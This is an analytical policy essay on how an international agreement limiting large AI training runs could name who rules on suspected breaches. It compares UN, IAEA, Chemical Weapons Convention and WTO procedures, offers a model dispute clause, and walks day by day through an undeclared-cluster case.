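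The drafters gave two reasons for letting parties act before a ruling. One is that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks necessary for its own security. They hope that deadlines of hours and days will persuade governments to wait, but they do not rely on it. The other is that the threat of force makes the agreement work. Similar agreements usually leave this threat unspoken, but the drafters preferred to state it openly so that potential violators understand the risk and the text can limit how others respond.

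The first reason accurately describes how powerful states behave. The United States invaded Iraq without a second resolution. But failing to prevent an attack is different from authorizing one. Under general international law, a government that acts on its own assessment does so at its own risk, and countermeasures may not involve force. Article XII removes much of that risk. The parties agree not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocative and not to retaliate against them, so a government that struck on mistaken evidence could claim that its victim had promised not to respond. The victim would probably reply that the strike was not measured, and each government would again be judging for itself.

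The legal basis is also doubtful. The article relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one in any ordinary sense. The Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. Even if the parties could consent in advance to attacks on their own data centres, they could not consent on behalf of countries that never joined, which Article XII also covers.

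The drafters' best argument is that, if superintelligence would kill everybody, striking the wrong warehouse is a smaller mistake than striking the right one a week too late. Somebody who accepts that premise might reasonably want a rule that allows fast action on incomplete evidence. But the rule covers much more than the danger used to justify it. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times their limit, and they chose the limit partly to leave a margin of safety below dangerous models. A run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore be a clear breach but, by their own account, would probably not threaten anybody's life. The requirements of necessity and proportionality should rule out an attack in such a case, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether they are met.

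Requiring "credible evidence" does not restrain a government much either. In February 2003 Powell believed he had presented credible evidence of Iraq's weapons to the Security Council. A review after an attack might make governments more careful, especially under the website draft, where the attacker could lose the vote, but it could not undo a war started over a misread satellite picture.

### Proposals that put the decision elsewhere

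In *Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) proposes that the United States and China declare large training runs to a joint secretariat. The proposal is narrower than MIRI's because it would not cap the runs. National laws would require laboratories and data centres to keep tamper-evident records, and the secretariat could request access when these did not match other evidence. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. Consequences could start with closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets. Daley does not say who would decide that a significant breach had occurred, and he writes that no verification protocol can settle "who is trusted to adjudicate ambiguous evidence". Defining breaches in advance would narrow the dispute and would be most useful in plain cases, such as an undeclared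 run far above the threshold.

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty" in 2024. The United States, China and other signatories would promise to halt unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. The signatories' public AI safety institutes would determine when that point had arrived. This would leave the technical question to professional model testers who do not work for the companies that build the models. Governments could also sign before agreeing on how near the danger is.

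The institutes belong to governments, however, and Barten's proposal needs them to reach a common view. If the American institute thought the point had come and the Chinese one did not, the United States would have to choose between stopping alone and ignoring its own experts. A treaty could avoid this by making one institute's warning enough to halt training everywhere, but then a government that was falling behind could use its institute to stop the leader. Once a halt begins, someone must also decide whether anybody has resumed training, and an institute that is good at testing models may have no access to a rival's data centres.

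The compute "pause button" that Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed in 2025 would control chips by tracking them, licensing their users and adding tamper-proof caps, which would stop a chip after a set number of operations. If such a cap worked, nobody would have to prove a breach afterwards, because a run that exceeded the limit would never finish. Whoever set the cap and chose who could have a licence to exceed it would make the important decisions in advance. An owner whose chips stopped by mistake would need somebody who could hear an appeal quickly, because an idle cluster is very expensive. If one government controlled the caps, every other user would depend on its judgment, and other governments are unlikely to accept that for data centres that serve their own militaries.

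*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that AI systems themselves make the decision. States would use AI agents built to carry out instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. If a minister told such an agent to falsify the records of a training run, it would not comply. This could make a state's promise more believable, because its government would need to replace or modify the agents before using them to cheat.

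But an agent can only refuse to breach a treaty under some interpretation of it. In the dispute between A and B, an agent working for B would have to classify the second model as either a new run or a continuation of the old one. If B trained the agent, it would probably learn B's interpretation and continue the run without classifying it as a breach. To give every party's agents the same interpretation, the parties would have to agree on one beforehand or appoint somebody whose rulings all the agents had to follow. Either way, they would still have to negotiate over who decides, and they would also have to check that the other side had installed the agreed version.

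The remaining position requires no agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that great powers could deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. They called the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally attack data centres. Each government would decide alone when a rival had gone too far.

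This arrangement needs no trust or consent, and to some extent it describes what governments can already do. In practice it is close to Article XII without the public statement, the last-resort rule or the later review. It also lacks the numerical limit, and a threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. Two nuclear powers might each believe that their own largest data centre was an ordinary commercial project and that the other's was a bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments explain their escalation steps to each other in advance. To be precise enough to rely on, those explanations would have to specify which projects are forbidden and what evidence would justify an attack, and an agreement would have to settle the same terms.

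## How should an AI agreement name its determiner?

Recent research on AI agreements deals mostly with detecting violations, and says little about who would rule on them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an agreement into its rules, the institution that enforces them and resolves disputes, and the technical mechanisms, but study only the mechanisms. Scher and Thiergart also leave enforcement aside. Drafters will therefore have to borrow from treaties on weapons and trade. Their text has to answer these questions:

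- Who reports the facts, and who decides whether they amount to a breach?
- How many votes does that decision need, and does the accused state vote?
- How strong must the evidence be?
- What are the deadlines, and what happens if they pass without a decision?
- Which breaches are more serious than others, and what follows from each?
- What can anybody order while the case is open?
- Who can correct a mistaken decision?
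- May a state ever act on its own judgment?

The answers depend on each other. For example, weak evidence may justify sending inspectors to a data centre but not imposing a trade embargo.

### Reporting and ruling

Inspectors should report the facts and leave the ruling to somebody else. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article works this way. After a challenge inspection, the inspectors report their factual findings and assess how much access and cooperation they received. Every member gets a copy of the report, and the Executive Council then reviews it. Inspectors under an AI agreement should make the same assessment of access, because only they will have seen how the state behaved at the site.

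The article also lists what the Council must address: whether the state broke the convention, whether the request for an inspection was within the convention's scope, and whether the accuser abused its right to request one. Under Resolution 1441, the Security Council only had to "consider the situation". Specific questions make it harder for a body to meet without reaching an answer.

### Choosing who rules

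A political council of governments can decide quickly and has the authority to impose consequences, but its members often vote with their allies. The Security Council is a particularly poor choice because the United States and China could each veto a ruling. It is also unclear whether governments want the Council involved. In December 2025 four of its members issued a statement on AI that took no position on AI governance. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, attributes the careful wording to disagreement among UN members about whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

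A court is more impartial but slower. WTO panels are fast by the standards of international litigation, yet even they are expected to take six months, or three in urgent cases, according to the WTO Center's *The legal text of WTO dispute settlement*. A court would therefore be more useful for reviewing a ruling than for making the first one.

A small panel of experts is probably the best choice for technical questions, such as whether two training runs are really one. Independent experts would be hard to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that only hundreds of people are critical to developing the most advanced models. Most people with recent experience of very large training runs therefore work for companies whose conduct the panel would judge. Former employees who have sold their shares could serve on the panel, but their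 knowledge would soon be out of date.

Politics can still affect an expert panel, because governments can fight over appointments, as they did at the WTO. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by requiring the parties to appoint the whole panel before the agreement takes effect, and by keeping members in office until their successors take office. A council of governments could then choose among consequences listed in the text, which would still be a political choice, but it could overturn the panel's ruling only by a large majority.

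### Who can block what

The table gives the number of votes needed to make or stop each decision under the rules described so far.

| Decision | What it takes | What stops it | Can the accused stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council measures under Chapter VII | 9 of 15 votes, with no permanent member against | 1 permanent member against, or 7 members withholding their votes | Yes, if it is a permanent member |
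| Return of UN sanctions on Iran (snapback) | Notice from 1 participant state | 9 of 15 votes to keep sanctions lifted, with no permanent member against | No |
| IAEA finding of non-compliance | A majority of votes cast (12 of the 22 cast in June 2025) | At least as many votes against as for | No |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | A request from 1 member | 31 of 41 Executive Council members, within 12 hours | No |
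| Chemical weapons finding of non-compliance | 28 of 41 Executive Council members | 14 members withholding their votes | No |
| Adoption of a WTO panel report | 1 member that wants it adopted | Every member present, or an appeal | Yes, by appealing to a body with no judges |
| Violation under the superintelligence treaty's website draft | 8 of 15 votes, or as few as 6 if only members present count | 8 members withholding their votes, or 6 staying away, which leaves no quorum | No |
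| Violation under the paper's version | The United States and China | Either of them | Yes, if it is one of the two |
| A and B's joint commission | 4 of 6 votes | 3 of 6 members | Yes |

The chemical weapons rules make it easy to start an inspection and much harder to reach a finding. This is a good model for AI, since an unnecessary inspection does less damage than a false finding. Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes on the Executive Council, even though the accuser and the accused cannot vote. If both sit on the Council, the inspection continues as long as nine of the other 39 members don't vote to stop it.

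Snapback gives too much power to an accuser that is a permanent member, because that accuser can veto the resolution that would stop the sanctions. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reports that in September 2025 France, the United Kingdom and the United States all voted against keeping the sanctions lifted. The draft resolution would have failed even if the other twelve members had supported it. If Germany had sent the notice alone and no permanent member had backed it, nine votes for the draft could have stopped the process. An AI agreement with many parties should let the accuser and the accused present their cases but not vote.

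### How much evidence for which measure

The evidence required should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a state is in breach. A measure prevents harm *L* if the state is guilty and causes harm *C* if it is innocent. The measure is worth taking if:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

In the earlier example of 10,000 monitored sites, a single alarm meant a 31% chance of a violation. At 31%, a measure is justified only if the harm to an innocent state is less than about 45% of the harm prevented. An inspection could easily meet that test, but broad sanctions might not. A second independent alarm raised the probability to about 98%, which would justify a measure even if the harm to an innocent state were almost fifty times the harm prevented.

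Governments will not agree on these numbers. Somebody who believes that superintelligence would kill everybody will set *L* so high that even a tiny probability justifies drastic action. Negotiators should therefore settle the standards of proof in advance and state them in words. They could require reasonable grounds for an inspection, proof that a breach is more likely than not for a minor finding, and clear and convincing evidence for a finding that a state exceeded the training limit. The panel would then apply these standards instead of debating in every case how dangerous AI is.

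### Deadlines and defaults

Whether a procedure is too slow depends on the size of the cluster. At 40% of their rated speed, the 20,000 chips in A's complaint would need about 145 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A cluster ten times larger would need about 14 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification, and an accuser whose doubts are not urgent may have to wait 60 days before asking for a special session of all members. That timetable would be fast enough for the smaller cluster but far too slow for the larger one.

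Faster monitoring would not help much by itself. Baker and colleagues note that speeding up verification by a few hours may not be worthwhile if governments then deliberate for days. The agreement needs somebody who can order a temporary halt before the final ruling. In the superintelligence draft, Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical staff change the training thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both accept it. A power to stop a suspicious cluster could work the same way, with a panel confirming or cancelling the order. That power would not help if a state completed a forbidden run before anybody noticed the cluster.

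The agreement also needs a default for every decision the procedure depends on, including appointments, which could be blocked under snapback. Resolution 2231 contains a second reversed default. A joint commission's recommendation to approve a nuclear-related sale to Iran took effect unless the Council rejected it within five working days. So negotiators were able to write such rules for routine decisions too.

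A default can also shift the dispute to whether the procedure started properly, as it did with snapback. At a later Council meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, Britain's representative cited more than 60 IAEA reports on Iran's nuclear escalation, but those reports could not settle whether snapback had been properly triggered. An AI agreement should list every condition for a valid complaint and name the person who decides whether the accuser has met them.

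### Graded responses

Evidence about AI training will often be ambiguous, and a choice between no response and full sanctions would suit such cases badly. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly forceful steps:

- **Clarification.** The verifier asks the state to explain. A permanent commission of experts can resolve many misunderstandings at this stage.
- **Focused investigation.** The verifier checks the suspicious site more intensively, for example by sampling more of its chips or interviewing more staff. The cost gives states a reason to keep good records.
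- **More intrusive checks.** Compliance software that normally reports only "yes" or "no" reveals more detail, and people may inspect records that only software had examined before.
- **Temporary pause.** In extreme cases, the state turns off some or all of its clusters during the investigation, which could be very expensive.
- **Partial penalty.** The other parties apply part of a penalty, or apply it with some probability.

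Partial penalties are meant to stop a state from assembling a large violation out of small, doubtful ones. Suppose a state takes five forbidden steps, and the evidence for each suggests a 40% chance of a breach. If a penalty requires a chance above 50%, the state is never penalized. If each step brings 40% of a penalty, the total equals two full penalties. But an innocent state with poor records would be penalized just as much, so partial penalties should be reversible. Extra inspections would be easier to defend than fines. Penalties imposed by lottery would be harder to defend than either, even if they deterred cheating equally well.

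The agreement should set out a separate consequence for each kind of breach, rather than threaten the same "serious consequences" for a late declaration, a refusal to admit inspectors and an illegal training run. Refusing inspectors should be a breach in its own right, so that responding to it doesn't require guessing what the state was hiding.

Precise limits encourage states to stay just below them. A second, lower threshold for supervision, like the one in the superintelligence draft, reduces this incentive because a state just below the ban's threshold is already being watched. Scher and colleagues also close a loophole involving less precise arithmetic by counting either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard format, whichever is higher. A state could still divide its work among projects that each look harmless, and a panel would have to judge whether they belonged together.

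Precision may also prevent governments from agreeing at all, as it probably would have with Resolution 1441. Negotiators who need ambiguity should leave it in the definition of a breach and be precise about who decides. A named panel can clarify a vague standard as it rules on cases, but without a panel, each government applies even a precise standard for itself. If neither side will accept any decider, a modest arrangement such as an incident hotline may still be worth having, but nobody should expect it to support penalties.

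A formal finding could also serve as an excuse for war, as Iranian officials complained after the IAEA Board's finding in June 2025. An AI agreement can list every consequence a finding may have and specify that no finding permits force. It should also specify whether a given breach counts as "material" under the law of treaties, because a material breach can release other parties from their obligations. These provisions would make it harder to construct a legal pretext, but they could not remove the right of self-defence under the UN Charter or restrain a government determined to attack.

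### When there are only two parties

Excluding the accused state from the vote works well in a council of 41 members, but in an agreement between the United States and China it would leave the accuser to decide alone. If the accused could vote, it could block any finding against itself.

The simplest arrangement is a joint commission that needs both governments to agree. Baker and colleagues quote a 1985 study of arms control that called continuing consultation in such a body perhaps the most important form of cooperation. The commission would be much more useful if a tied vote triggered limited measures. For example, a tie could let inspectors into a suspicious data centre and pause its chips for two weeks, but not establish a breach. This would keep the accused from blocking an investigation by voting no, without letting the accuser win penalties by refusing to compromise. To prevent harassment,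 the parties could limit such complaints each year. The superintelligence draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country.

A neutral chair could break the tie over whether a breach occurred. The two governments would then argue over who should be chair, so the agreement needs a way to end that argument. At the WTO, if the parties do not agree on a panel within 20 days, the organization's Director-General can choose it. The United States and China might not trust any official with that power. They could instead agree on nine names when they sign and let each side strike out four, which would always leave at least one.

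The usual objection, that great powers will not accept a binding ruling from an outsider, is probably true of their most important military projects but not in general. The United States accepted arbitration over Pan Am's flights to Paris, and great powers have joined the WTO. However, the disputes in these cases were about money, and the United States stopped cooperating with the WTO's appeals system when it disliked the results.

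Narrowing the chair's powers would make the proposal easier to accept. The chair could decide whether a breach had occurred and order short pauses, and the agreement would set the consequences in advance. Both governments could keep the right to withdraw with a year's notice. A great power might still ignore a ruling against it, but other countries would have a judgment from someone other than its rival.

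Alternatively, the parties could base the decision on readings from equipment that both trust. A sealed device would measure a cluster's computation, and a reading above the limit would trigger the agreed consequence without a vote. Baker and colleagues describe how the parties might build trust in such devices, borrowing from nuclear inspections. Inspectors would read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner could open a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions. But a device can monitor a cluster only if somebody has attached it. And if the owner claimed that the device had malfunctioned, the parties would again have to decide who was right.

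Baker and colleagues also recommend that several parties approve any enforcement through verification equipment, to guard against abuse. With only two parties, requiring both to approve would give the accused a veto. If each party and the neutral chair held a key, and any two keys were enough, none of them could order or block enforcement alone.

The last arrangement lets each government decide for itself, but only after it has given notice, published its evidence and waited. It could then suspend its own matching obligations. This requires the least of governments and is closest to what they already do, but they may still disagree about the facts after the waiting period, as happened in the INF dispute. Publishing evidence can also expose an intelligence source, although a government could show the most sensitive material to the chair in confidence.

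A sensible US-China agreement could combine these arrangements. Trusted devices would handle declared clusters, a neutral chair would settle disputes about the devices and about undeclared clusters, and either side could suspend its obligations if that procedure failed.

### A model clause

The following illustrative clause assumes that A and B have banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, set up a joint inspectorate, and promised to declare every cluster of more than 1,000 AI chips, whatever its use.

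1. **Facts.** Inspectors shall report what they found and what access they received. They shall not state whether a party is in breach.
2. **Complaint.** A party that suspects a breach shall send its evidence to the other party and the chair. The other party shall answer within five days.
3. **Inspection.** If the answer does not satisfy the complaining party, it may demand an inspection. The other party shall admit inspectors within 48 hours, unless the chair finds the demand abusive.
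4. **Panel.** Each party shall appoint one member. Before this agreement takes effect, the parties shall draw up nine names for the chair, strike out up to four each, and draw lots among the rest. Two votes decide. If only the chair and one other member attend and they disagree, the chair decides.
5. **Pause.** The chair may order a party to turn off a cluster that could exceed the training limit before the panel rules. The order lapses 30 days after the complaint unless the panel extends it.
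6. **Ruling.** Within 21 days of the complaint, the panel shall decide whether any of these breaches occurred:
   - *Failure to declare*, if more likely than not. The party shall declare the cluster within five days and accept monitoring for a year.
   - *Obstruction*, meaning refusal of access or destruction of records, if more likely than not. The party shall keep the cluster off until inspectors finish their work.
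   - *Excess training*, on clear and convincing evidence. The party shall delete the model under supervision and keep the cluster off for six months.
7. **Failure of the procedure.** If the panel misses its deadline or a party disobeys an order or ruling, the other party may suspend its matching obligations ten days after it publishes its evidence.
8. **Review.** Either party may request a second panel under a different chair, which shall rule within 60 days. If the final ruling finds no breach, the complaining party shall resume any suspended obligations and pay the cost of the pause.
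9. **Limits.** Neither party shall otherwise act on its own finding of a breach. No ruling authorizes the use of force.

### An undeclared cluster, day by day

On day 0, A complains about a warehouse in B. Satellite pictures and shipping records suggest that it holds 40,000 undeclared AI chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that they have been running for 30 days. At 40% of their rated speed, they perform about 1.38 × 10²⁴ operations a day. If they are training a single model, it will reach the limit on day 42. The panel must rule by day 21, so the chair does not order a pause.

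On day 4, B answers that the chips belong to a drug company, which uses them to simulate molecules. B thought it had to declare only clusters used for AI. The duty in effect covers AI chips whatever their use, so B has more or less admitted that it failed to declare them. Its answer doesn't show whether anybody also trained a model there.

**Day 5.** A demands an inspection. The chair does not find the demand abusive.

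On day 7, inspectors enter and confirm the number of chips. Electricity records show that the cluster started 55 days before the complaint, not 30. It could therefore reach the limit on day 17, before the panel's deadline.

**On day 8**, the chair orders the cluster switched off. By then the chips have run for 63 days, long enough for about 8.7 × 10²⁵ operations. At $2 per chip per hour, a price Baker and colleagues use for a common AI chip, the pause costs about $1.9 million a day.

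**Days 9 to 18.** The inspectors test the company's explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to check work that a company says is not AI. Inspectors can study the code, look at how data moved between the chips, or use a checking method designed for that kind of work. If the work is not sensitive, the company can show it to the inspectors. Here, the inspectors rerun a random sample of the simulations on a small cluster that both governments trust.

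They confirm that simulations used 80% of the 60.5 million available chip-hours. The company has no records for the other 12.1 million and blames a storage failure. Even at full speed, those hours could have supplied only:

12.1 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations

This is less than half the limit, so A and B do not need to agree on how efficiently the chips ran. A objects that B might have started the model in a declared data centre and moved it to the warehouse. The inspectors check the declared clusters and find no gap large enough to account for the missing 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

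On **day 21**, the panel finds a failure to declare by two votes to one, with B's member dissenting. It also rejects the obstruction charge by two to one, with A's member dissenting, because the chair is not persuaded that anybody destroyed the records deliberately. All three members agree that nobody has proved excess training. The chips can restart, and B has until day 26 to declare them and accept monitoring. The 13-day pause has cost about $25 million, which A does not have to pay because there was a breach.

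The outcome would be much worse if B refused to admit the inspectors on day 7. The panel could quickly rule that B had obstructed the inspection, without proving that anybody had trained a model, and B's member could not block the ruling by staying away. But if B also ignored an order to turn off the chips, a forbidden run could still reach the limit on day 17. Even if the panel ruled on day 8 and A published its evidence the same day, A could not suspend its own obligations until day 18. A would then have a lawful response that did not involve force, and other governments would have a ruling from a neutral chair. But A's main remedy would be permission to train a larger model of its own, which the agreement was meant to prevent.
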